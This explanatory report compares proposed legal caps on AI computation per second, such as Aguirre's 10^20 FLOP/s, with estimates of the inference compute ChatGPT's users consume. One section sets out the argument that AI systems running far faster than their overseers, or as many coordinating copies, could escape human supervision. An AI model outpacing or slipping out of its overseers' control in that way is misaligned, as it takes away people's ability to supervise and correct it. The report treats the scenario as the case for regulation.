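# How much computation mass chatbot services use, compared with proposed caps on AI compute rates

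## What would a cap on AI computation per second limit?

A compute-rate cap is a proposed legal limit on how many arithmetic operations per second an AI system may perform while it runs. Supporters of such caps want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human experts at nearly every intellectual task. They focus on computation because governments can measure and restrict it more easily than they can measure a model's abilities. The best-known proposal sets the limit at 10^20 operations per second. No country has adopted a limit of this kind. It is unclear whether one would affect ordinary products such as ChatGPT, because that depends on which operations a regulator adds together.

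### Units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate that the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) cites in *Close the Gates*. FLOP measure the total amount of calculation, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measure its rate, as kilometres per hour measure speed. A top consumer graphics card of 2024 could reach about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would equal the combined peak rate of roughly 300,000 such cards. The Institute for Law & AI notes in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* that people who write about AI policy use "compute" for both the hardware and the amount of calculation.

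Inference is running a trained model to produce answers. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word answer is about 400 tokens. For each token, the chips perform about two floating-point operations (FLOP), a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter the token passes through. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. A model with one trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

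AI companies run these models on specialised chips. Analysts usually measure these chips against Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. A chip's rating can change tenfold depending on the precision, meaning the number of digits it keeps.

A chip's rated capacity is the number of operations per second it can carry out at its specified peak. Performed compute is the number it actually carries out for users, and utilisation is performed compute divided by rated capacity. A company with 1,000 H100s has a rated capacity of 10^18 FLOP/s. If those chips perform 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s of useful work, utilisation is 20%. At that utilisation, a cap on rated capacity would limit the company to a fifth of the useful work that the same cap on performed compute would allow.

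### Why limit the running of AI as well as its training

Most compute policy concerns training, for reasons Aguirre gives in *Close the Gates*. Total training computation has been a good proxy for what a general-purpose model can do, regulators can count it with little ambiguity once they have settled the counting rules, and the chips it requires are scarce. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of them. A government that controls this supply chain can stop a very large training run without having to judge the resulting model.

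A limit on training does little once a model exists, because its owner can still get more work out of it by copying it onto more chips or running each copy faster.

Aguirre objects to speed because people cannot supervise a process that runs much faster than they do. He compares it to being the chief executive of a company in which everyone else works 100 times faster. The chief executive could hold every formal power and still understand almost nothing of what the company did. Aguirre argues that a limit on run speed would keep the most powerful and general parts of an AI system from greatly outpacing the people who oversee them. He also worries about copies, because he thinks many highly capable systems that run in parallel at high speed, and share what they learn far more efficiently than people can, would probably amount to a superintelligence even if no single system did.

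Beginning with OpenAI's o-series, developers have built models that calculate for longer before answering and give better answers as a result, so capability now depends partly on the computation used to run a model (inference). The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* from the Centre for the Governance of AI says that training thresholds may therefore become less useful as triggers for scrutiny. Inference also doesn't need a single huge data centre, as a large training run does, so a developer can spread it over many sites.

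The speed argument is about how fast one AI works compared with its overseers, and the argument from copies is about many instances working together. Neither has much to do with a million people separately asking a chatbot for recipes. But a cap in FLOP/s does not distinguish between these cases, because a thousand copies coordinating on one project perform as many operations per second as a thousand copies serving unconnected customers.

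### The proposals

Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has published two versions of a rate cap. The first is in *Close the Gates* (September 2024), and the second, with the figure of 10^20, is in the chapter *How to not build AGI* of *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025). *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years, includes a third cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the numbers from several such plans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues for a long international halt. Its researchers' proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would monitor chips and limit training but would not cap speed.

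| Proposal | Hard cap on rate | Closer oversight begins at | Hard limit on training | What the rate figure applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, September 2024 | 10^16 FLOP/s | linked clusters able to reach 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | inference on a given neural network |
| Keep the Future Human, March 2025 | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^27 FLOP | "AI model outputs" |
| *A Narrow Path*, as Koopmanschap and Barten list it | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | a processing speed, with no further detail |
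| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | none | more than 16 H100-equivalents, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | groups of chips, by rated capacity |

Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten examined, only the two in the middle rows of this table set a strict limit in FLOP/s. A plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues limits only training, to 10^25 FLOP. Four others deal with verification and do not specify thresholds.

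Under Aguirre's 2025 proposal, countries that host AI systems would impose a hard limit on "the compute rate of AI model outputs", starting at 10^20 FLOP/s and adjustable later. Developers would also have to report the total FLOP and speed of every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, at first through good-faith quarterly estimates and later through cryptographically verified figures attached to each output. In the *Keep the Future Human* *Appendixes*, Aguirre places any model above either hard limit in the top risk tier, where both training and deployment are prohibited until an international agreement raises the cap. Developers who stay at or below a tenth of the caps could claim relief from the strict liability he wants for highly autonomous, general and capable systems.

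A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s equals the rated capacity of about 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips alone would cost about $3 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so a fleet at the cap would draw about 100 megawatts.

The size of each threshold also affects how a government could enforce it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal data centres above roughly 10 megawatts because their cooling equipment is recognisable. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, Aguirre's reporting threshold, the chillers resemble those of a hospital or a hotel. At 100, the licensing threshold listed for *A Narrow Path*, all the equipment fits in a 12-metre container. An inspector could probably find a single site running at 10^20 FLOP/s, but enforcing the lower thresholds would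 mean tracking the chips themselves.

*Keep the Future Human* proposes that chip makers build in controls that restrict which chips may connect to one another, meter the computation a user may perform, or hold a model below a set speed. Any group of chips with fast connections and a capacity of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep calculating. This requirement depends on the hardware's capacity, whereas the legal cap applies to the rate at which a model uses computation to produce its outputs. A half-idle cluster could therefore need permission to operate even if the models running on it stayed well under the cap.

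Aguirre accepts that compute is an imprecise basis for a limit, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He also expects a fixed limit to become outdated. A study he cites found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the efficiency of running the strongest models improved at that rate, 10^20 FLOP/s would in five years do the work of about 10^22 FLOP/s today. He therefore proposes letting an international agency lower the limit, or raise it if safety methods improve.

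### Where the number 10^20 comes from

Aguirre gives no reason for choosing 10^20 FLOP/s in the chapter or the appendixes. He does say that his training limit, 10^27 FLOP, was more than any AI system had used when he wrote, and that a better understanding of how capability scales might justify a different figure. He adds that the reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds to about 1,000 H100s, and that a cluster of that size would need several months to perform 10^25 FLOP.

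Aguirre's hard limits, 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for computing rate, are each a hundred times the reporting thresholds of 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s. A cluster running at the threshold rate would reach the training threshold in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, and one running at the capped rate would reach the training limit in the same time. Aguirre may have set the training limit first and then raised the rate by the same proportion, though this is a guess from the numbers. If so, the rate cap describes a cluster that could complete a forbidden training run in about four months, and it has no particular connection with how fast a running AI becomes dangerous.

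The 2024 cap was based on the speed at which people process text. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre estimated that a GPT-4-class model needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to match that speed, and he noted that rough estimates of the human brain's computing capacity fall in the same range. He set the cap at the upper end. Its purpose is to hold models to about human speed so that people can still supervise them.

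The estimate behind it is less reliable. It multiplies about seven tokens per second, which Aguirre treats as the speed of human thought, by a leaked figure of 560 trillion FLOP per token. At two operations per active parameter, a model would need 280 trillion active parameters to use that much computation, but the largest models with published sizes have only a few trillion parameters in total. The leaked figure therefore looks about a thousand times too high as a count of operations performed. It might make more sense as the rated server capacity occupied by each token. The example model above, with 100 billion active parameters, needs only about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to produce seven tokens per second, so a cap of 10^16 FLOP/s on computation performed would let its operator run about 7,000 such streams at once.

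If the limit applies to rated capacity, 10^16 FLOP/s is ten H100s, slightly more than one standard eight-chip server. A limit that low would have made it hard to serve any large model commercially in the usual way, with many users sharing one group of chips. Between the two versions, Aguirre raised the training limit tenfold and the rate limit ten-thousandfold. He does not explain the second change. It weakens the link with human speed, because the new limit equals 100,000 H100s and running one AI at a human pace does not take that many.

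For *A Narrow Path*, Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^19 FLOP/s as a strict threshold and 10^17 FLOP/s as a regulated one, which in this plan means a licence is required. They do not say whether these limits apply to each running AI system or to each data centre. The data centre seems more likely, though this is an inference. At 10^19 FLOP/s, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, so a limit on each data centre would give governments a long time to notice a forbidden run. The distinction matters a great deal for chatbots, because a company could comply with a limit on each data centre by spreading its chips over more data centres, but this would not help if the limit applied to each running system.

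### Monitoring chips in place of a speed limit

The MIRI agreement, proposed by Scher and colleagues, would restrict inference less. It would halt new training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22, while letting people keep using existing AI models. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The number of operations per second would help determine which groups of chips to watch, but a chatbot service could grow without limit as long as its chips stayed under inspection and did permitted work.

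They omit inference because they think there is less need to control how people run models if developers never train one that could cause a catastrophe. They concede that once a model capable of catastrophic harm through inference exists, governments would have to control running as well as training, and that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". So their case for leaving inference alone holds only if the halt takes effect before anyone trains such a model. Aguirre's rate cap would still restrict the use of a dangerous model trained despite the training limit, but it would also apply to every harmless service big enough to reach the cap.

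### What the law covers now, and what counts as one system

As of September 2026, laws in force set computation thresholds for training but not for inference. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has imposed extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump rescinded it. A legislator who wanted a rate cap would therefore have no legal definition to borrow, and the proposals offer different definitions. Aguirre's 2024 proposal refers to inference on "a given neural network". His 2025 version refers to a model's outputs and, elsewhere in the same chapter, to an AI system made up of connected networks and other software. His accounting rules for the 2025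 version do not by themselves settle which of these the cap would cover.

It is easier to decide which operations to count together for training than for a deployed model, because a training run is one project with one product. The operator of a deployed model may run thousands of copies on separate groups of chips, with each copy answering many people at once who may have no connection to each other.

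The example model uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on performed compute would permit 500 million tokens per second. If the cap applied to each person's conversation, it would have no practical effect, since the model could write the equivalent of several thousand novels every second. If it applied to everyone using the model, it would allow about 70 million simultaneous streams at seven tokens per second each, which a worldwide service might conceivably approach. If it applied to each copy of the model on its own group of chips, its strictness would fall between these two cases, and the operator could lower each copy's rate by dividing the same users among more copies. A cap "per system" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies whether millions of people using one model count as using the same system.

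## How much computation does one chat reply take?

However a regulator defines the boundaries of a system, the system's computation rate is the number of tokens it processes each second multiplied by the computation per token. Companies sometimes publish how many messages or tokens they handle, but they rarely publish the computation per token, so analysts estimate it from the size of the model.

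### Two operations per active parameter

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is matrix multiplication, which combines a list of n input numbers with a grid of parameters that has m rows and n columns. To produce one output number, the chip multiplies the n input numbers by the n parameters in one row and adds up the products. Doing this for every row takes mn multiplications and almost as many additions, or about two operations per parameter.

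A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts, and each token skips most of them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published the dimensions of one such model, Kimi K2.6, which it released in April 2026 for anyone to download. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* page, the model has 61 layers, and in 60 of them each token goes through 8 of 384 experts plus one that every token shares. Each expert holds three grids of 7,168 by 2,048 parameters, about 44 million in all. The nine experts that a token uses in each of those 60 layers add up to about 24 billion parameters, and the rest of the network brings the total that the token uses to 32 billion. All the experts together hold about a trillion.

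Kimi K2.6 therefore needs 2 × 32 billion, or 6.4 × 10^10, FLOP per token. Both parameter counts match those in *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report on the first model in the series.

### A ChatGPT reply and its open-model equivalent

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's use of resources, applied this rule to ChatGPT in February 2025 to estimate how much electricity a query uses. Its reference model was GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. Epoch had earlier put it at roughly 200 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 100 to 400 billion. For the query estimate it took the top of that range and assumed that a quarter of the parameters are active. It also assumed a reply of 500 tokens, or about 400 words:

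500 tokens × 2 FLOP × 100 billion active parameters = 10^14 FLOP

An H100 working at its full 16-bit speed would need a tenth of a second for the computation Epoch estimated. Epoch deliberately chose high values for its inputs. Replies in a large dataset of chatbot conversations averaged between 260 and 270 tokens, and if GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters and a quarter of them are active, it uses 50 billion per token. With those inputs, a reply takes about 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP, roughly a quarter of Epoch's estimate.

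The same 500-token reply from Kimi K2.6 takes 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP. Moonshot's larger Kimi K3, released in July 2026, activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, so its reply takes 1.04 × 10^14 FLOP. One of the largest open models of 2026 therefore uses almost exactly as much computation per reply as Epoch guessed for GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, gives 49 billion active parameters for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and 13 billion for its V4-Flash, both from April 2026. A 500-token reply from V4-Flash takes 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP, an eighth of Epoch's figure for GPT-4o.

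A model's total size is a poor guide to how much computation a reply takes. Epoch found ratios of total to active parameters from about 3.6 to 1, in models by the French company Mistral, to almost 20 to 1 in DeepSeek-V3. The ratio is 31 to 1 in Kimi K2.6 and 33 to 1 in V4-Pro. If GPT-4o has 400 billion parameters in total, it would have 111 billion active parameters at the lowest of these ratios and 12 billion at the highest.

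### Prompts, stored prompts and hidden reasoning

The two-operation rule applies to prompt tokens as well as reply tokens, because every prompt token passes through the same layers before the model can answer. A one-line question adds almost no computation, but a 10,000-token document, about the length of a short academic paper, adds twenty times as much as a 500-token reply needs. The table applies the rule to five kinds of request.

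| Request | Tokens processed | Kimi K2.6 (32 billion active) | A model with 100 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, 500-token reply | 500 | 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^14 FLOP |
| Same, with 750 hidden reasoning tokens | 1,250 | 8.0 × 10^13 | 2.5 × 10^14 |
| 500-token reply about a new 10,000-token document | 10,500 | 6.7 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^15 |
| Follow-up of 100 tokens with the document stored, 500-token reply | 600 | 3.8 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^14 |
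| 6,000 tokens read, 800 written | 6,800 | 4.4 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^15 |

The last row is close to the average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites that average from 100 trillion tokens of traffic, and gives a typical input of around 25,000 tokens for coding agents. Developers' requests are probably larger than an ordinary chat user's, but they show that only a small part of the computation may go into text that anyone reads.

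The rule itself also fails for long texts, because it leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with all the tokens before it. Epoch counts the extra operations per token as 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers. The terms d_k and d_v are the lengths of the key and the value, two short lists of numbers that the model keeps for each earlier token, and heads are parallel copies of the comparison. Kimi K2.6 has 64 heads, 61 layers and a nominal length of 128 for each list, so reading one token takes about 2 million FLOP for every token before it. Writing a token takes three to four times as much, because the model then works directly on a compressed form of the keys and values to move less data.

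When K2.6 answers an 8,000-token prompt, attention takes 5 to 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, nearly as much as the parameters do. After a 128,000-token prompt, attention takes 8 × 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token, 12 to 16 times as much as the parameters. Newer designs reduce this. According to the news site The Decoder, DeepSeek's V4 models compress tokens and compare each one with only some of the others, so long contexts need far less computation.

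Epoch's estimate for GPT-4o shows the same pattern in energy use. A short question with a 500-token reply uses about 0.3 watt-hours. A 10,000-token input raises this to about 2.5 watt-hours, and a 100,000-token input raises it to almost 40 watt-hours. Epoch assumed that the computation for attention grows with the square of the input length, but noted that Google must already have found a more efficient method, since it offers inputs of one to two million tokens.

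Most services avoid processing the same text twice. A chatbot receives the whole earlier conversation again with each new message, but if the operator has kept the keys and values for that text, the chips need to process only the new tokens. In a conversation of ten rounds, each with a 100-token question and a 500-token reply, the model would read 28,000 tokens and write 5,000 without storage. With storage it reads 1,000 and writes 5,000, which is less than a fifth as many tokens in all. Stored text still takes part in attention, which roughly doubles the K2.6 figure for the follow-up question in the table. It also occupies memory, about 35 kilobytes per token for K2.6, and an operator who deletes it to make room has to process the text again. If a published token count includes stored tokens, treating them all as new overstates the computation.

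Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps, usually hidden from the user, before the visible answer. For its analysis, Epoch gave several models five questions from the author's own chat history. GPT-4o's answers averaged 540 tokens, compared with about 1,400 for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini and about 1,800 for DeepSeek's R1. Five questions are far too few for a reliable average, as Epoch said, but this is the best direct comparison in its analysis, and it suggests that reasoning models produce 2.5 to 3.3 times as many tokens. Tools that research a question at length before replying use much more computation. Epoch called OpenAI's Deep Research "certainly far more compute-intensive" than a simple query, but gave no number.

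Computation for images and voice is harder to estimate. Kimi K2.6 reads images with a separate component of 400 million parameters, about 1% of the parameters active for each text token, so an uploaded image probably takes little more computation than the tokens it is converted into. Epoch left out image generation and said it was unclear how many tokens a spoken conversation with GPT-4o uses. Estimates based on text tokens will be too low for services that produce many images or much speech, but these sources don't show by how much.

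### Why chips run below their rated speed

Epoch's reply would take a tenth of a second on an H100 if the chip ran at its full arithmetic speed. Epoch assumed 10% utilisation, which raises the time to about one second. Utilisation is low mainly because chips can calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory.

Epoch's 2026 article calculates this for Kimi K2.6 running on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia Blackwell chips. At 4-bit precision, the rack can perform 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s and move 576 terabytes per second between memory and processors. The model's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. To write one more token for each user, the rack must move all 500 gigabytes from memory to the processors, which takes 0.87 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one user's token takes well under a thousandth of that time.

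Operators get around this by batching, or serving many users together. The rack loads the parameters once and applies them to everyone's next token. Loading each user's stored keys and values adds about half a microsecond. The arithmetic takes 0.3 or 0.5 microseconds per user, as Epoch uses both figures at different points in its derivation. The processors are therefore doing arithmetic for only 3 to 5% of the time they spend writing with 100 users, and 20 to 33% with 870 users.

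When the rack reads a prompt, all the tokens are available at once, so it loads the parameters once and applies them to 8,000 tokens from every user in the batch. For 870 users, Epoch's formulas give about 870 milliseconds of arithmetic and only about 1.3 milliseconds of moving data. Arithmetic is the bottleneck, so the chips can work much closer to their rated speed than when generating a reply.

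Operators can overlap reading prompts and writing replies with a technique called chunked prefill, in which the rack reads the next batch's prompts while it waits for memory. In Epoch's example with 870 users, the two steps would take about 2,170 milliseconds in sequence and about 1,300 when overlapped. Larger batches bring no further gain because the processors are already fully occupied. With 25,000-token prompts, the limit comes at only 130 users because reading makes up much more of the work.

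Another technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. Epoch estimates that this triples generation speed at a given batch size and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The two-operation rule slightly undercounts computation here because it counts only delivered tokens, while the main model also performs operations on guesses it rejects.

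Real systems fall short of this idealised model. Epoch fitted it to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same core design as K2.6, and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. With these corrections, and with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, one rack writes about 400,000 tokens per second and reads eight times as many, for a total of 3.6 million. At 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, that is 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 32% of the rack's 4-bit rating. Including attention raises this to nearly 40%. These estimates are partly extrapolated, because the largest benchmark runs used much less hardware than a full rack. Epoch's uncorrected model overestimated the benchmark results fivefold on average, though by less at high volumes.

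Epoch's earlier article gave two reasons for its 10% utilisation figure. The first was that inference achieves lower utilisation than training, which often reaches 30 to 50%. The second was a comparison of prices with costs for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta that uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. A million tokens take about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. At a rental price of $2 an hour, an H100 running at its full 8-bit speed would supply that for 22 cents, yet companies hosting the model charged $3.50 on average. If they made no profit, their chips ran at about 6% of that speed, which Epoch rounded to 10%.

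The prices in the comparison have to cover chips that sit idle at night and any profit the host makes, while the benchmark runs have a steady stream of requests. The price comparison also covers only the writing of tokens, which is the slowest part of the work relative to a chip's rating. A fleet that reaches 40% of its rated speed when fully loaded, but has enough requests for only half the day, would average 20%. For a real chatbot service, anything from 10 to 40% is defensible, with the lower end for short questions and uneven demand and the upper end for long prompts and chips that are always busy.

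### The same chip at 16, 8 and 4 bits

The 32% utilisation calculated from Epoch's throughput figure is relative to the rack's 4-bit rating. Relative to its 16-bit rating of 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, utilisation would be 128%.

The rating rises because shorter numbers need simpler circuits and less memory traffic. Shortening a model's parameters loses some accuracy, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with about 65,000 for a 16-bit number. Developers have learned to keep that loss small. Epoch says that many companies hosting open models use 8 bits, and it assumed 4-bit parameters for K2.6.

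Nvidia's data sheet rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, but these figures apply only when the chip can skip half of the calculations because they involve zeros, which is called sparsity. Dense ratings, which include no skipping, are half as high. The table gives dense ratings, taken from SemiAnalysis for Blackwell and from Nvidia for Rubin, the generation that followed Blackwell in 2026.

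| Chip | 16-bit FLOP/s | 8-bit FLOP/s | 4-bit FLOP/s | Chips needed for 10^18 FLOP/s at 16, 8 and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 × 10^15 | 1.98 × 10^15 | not listed | 1,010; 505; – |
| Blackwell (in a GB200 rack) | 2.5 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 | 10 × 10^15 | 400; 200; 100 |
| Rubin | 4 × 10^15 | 17.5 × 10^15 | 35 × 10^15 | 250; 57; 29 |

Aguirre seems to have mixed precisions when he explained his threshold. In a footnote he equates 10^18 FLOP/s, "very roughly", with 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200s. The H100 number is right at 16 bits, but at that precision 100 B200s provide only a quarter of 10^18 FLOP/s. The B200 number works at 4 bits, where Nvidia rates an eight-chip B200 system at 7.2 × 10^16 dense FLOP/s, or 9 × 10^15 per chip. It also works at 8 bits with the sparse rating. At any one precision listed for both chips, and counting sparsity the same way, a B200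 provides about two and a half times the FLOP/s of an H100, while the footnote implies ten times.

He may have been thinking of how much faster the newer chip answers questions, for which Nvidia claims an even larger advantage. But that speed is measured in tokens, and his threshold is in FLOP/s. The footnote's estimate of several months to reach the training threshold fits only the H100s, which would take about four months. At the same 16-bit precision, a hundred Blackwell chips would take 15 months.

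Aguirre's appendix on compute accounting doesn't specify a numerical precision, and the omission matters more for newer chips. Going from 16 to 4 bits multiplies a Blackwell chip's rating by 4 and a Rubin chip's by almost 9. Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, which have a combined rating of 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1.4 × 10^21 at 4 bits. Under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on rated capacity, the data centre would be at 1.6 times the limit if rated at 16 bits and 14 times the limit if rated at 4 bits.

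One remedy is to weight operations by precision, as a proposal for international limits on large training runs would do using a unit called "standard FLOP". An 8-bit multiplication counts as 1 standard FLOP, a 4-bit one as 0.7, a 16-bit one as 1.2 and a 32-bit one as 1.3. The weights are negotiable, but ideally they would rest on evidence, such as how well models predict text when developers train them identically except for the number format.

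These weights narrow the gap in rated capacity between precisions but do not close it. A Blackwell chip would be rated at 7 × 10^15 standard FLOP/s at 4 bits and 3 × 10^15 at 16 bits, a ratio of 2.3, compared with 4 for the raw ratings. For Rubin, the ratio would still be about 5. A regulator who limits rated capacity would therefore also have to specify a reference precision.

Weighting works better for computation actually performed than for rated capacity. K2.6 needs 6.4 × 10^10 raw FLOP per token at every precision, because the number of multiplications and additions doesn't change. In standard FLOP, it would need 4.5 × 10^10 per token if all the arithmetic were in 4 bits and 7.7 × 10^10 if it were all in 16 bits, less than a twofold difference. A cap on performed compute is therefore much less sensitive to number format than a cap on rated capacity.

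### Low, central and high values

| Estimate | Active parameters | FLOP per token | FLOP for a 500-token reply to a short question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 billion | 3 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| Central | 100 billion | 2 × 10^11 | 10^14 |
| High | 500 billion | 10^12 | 5 × 10^14 |

The low value is for a service that answers most questions with a small model, about the size of DeepSeek's V4-Flash. This is plausible for free users. When Epoch made its estimate, ChatGPT's free tier relied more on GPT-4o mini, which cost developers less than a tenth as much as GPT-4o.

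The central value matches Epoch's assumption for GPT-4o and the published size of Kimi K3. Prices suggest that GPT-5.5, a closed model released in April 2026, is about the same size. OpenAI charges developers 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot charges for K2.6. Epoch guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If those guesses are right and serving cost is proportional to active parameters, GPT-5.5 would have about 120 billion. This estimate is rough because serving costs also depend on speed, prompt length and batch size. Epoch concludes only that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than K2.6.

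The high value of 10^12 FLOP per token allows for a very large closed model or long contexts. Llama 3.1 405B needs 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and K2.6 needs almost 10^12 when it writes after a 128,000-token prompt. The high value is probably too high as an average over all users of a mass-market chatbot.

These figures are raw operations performed, at any precision. They apply to each token the model writes, including hidden reasoning, and to each prompt token it reads for the first time. At 10 to 40% utilisation, the hardware's rated capacity is 2.5 to 10 times larger than the compute performed.

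## How much computation do ChatGPT's users consume?

In July 2025, ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day. Silberling (2025), in *ChatGPT users send 2.5 billion prompts a day*, reports that OpenAI gave this number to the news site Axios, and that about 330 million of the messages came from the United States. At 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token reply, the calculation is short:

2.5 × 10^9 messages ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 29,000 messages per second

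29,000 messages per second × 10^14 FLOP ≈ 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s

At 10% utilisation, OpenAI would have needed a rated capacity of about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 29,000 H100s, to answer ChatGPT users' messages. That is about three times 10^19 FLOP/s and 29% of 10^20 FLOP/s. The compute performed is a tenth of the rated capacity, which is less than a third of 10^19 FLOP/s and about 3% of 10^20 FLOP/s.

At the lower estimate of 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP per reply, the performed compute falls to about 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

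The message count itself is fairly solid. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's own logs to count 2.63 billion messages a day in late June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. For July, it gives 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or 2.57 billion a day. Some of the researchers work at OpenAI, so the study is not an independent check on what the company told Axios. The count covers messages that people sent on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and excludes those sent on the Business, Enterprise and Education plans.

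### More users since 2025

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a daily message count since then. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still lists 2.5 billion as the latest official figure. OpenAI has kept publishing user counts, which rose from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to more than 900 million in early 2026. At its developer conference in September 2026, chief executive Sam Altman put the number at 1.2 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, an interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead Adam Fry, reports that the last 200 million users arrived in 60 days.

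In July 2025, 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If that average still holds, 1.2 billion people send 31 billion messages a week, which is 4.4 billion a day or 51,000 a second. At 10^14 FLOP per message, that takes 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The average number of messages per user may have risen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If the average rose by half, the total would be 6.6 billion messages a day and 7.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It probably hasn't risen that much, because the average of 26 already included many long-standing users, and the 200 million newcomers, a sixth of all users, are presumably still in their early months, when people send fewer messages.

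Google's search volume provides a rough check on the estimate of 4.4 billion messages a day. Fry told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT gets about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google gets searches. Google's parent company gave its volume in 2025 as 5 trillion searches a year, or 13.7 billion a day, and a fifth of that is 2.7 billion. Those queries would be 62% of 4.4 billion messages, but Chatterji and colleagues classed only 49% of messages as "asking", meaning that the user wants information or advice. So either Fry counts search-like queries generously or the true total is above 4.4 billion, perhaps 5 or 6 billion. It is unlikely to have stayed at 2.5 billion.

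### Longer answers and more reading

Reasoning models probably add more computation than the new users do. In Epoch's small test, they produced 2.5 to 3.3 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't publish the share of messages that go to reasoning models. If half do, and those replies use three times as many tokens, the average reply doubles from 500 tokens to 1,000, and 4.4 billion messages a day require 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If every message went to a reasoning model, the total would be 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

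OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 to finish tasks by more direct routes with fewer tokens, according to *OpenAI supera la soglia del miliardo di utenti attivi* (2026), a report by the Italian news agency AGI. The report doesn't give the size of the reduction, and OpenAI made the claim while business customers were complaining about cost.

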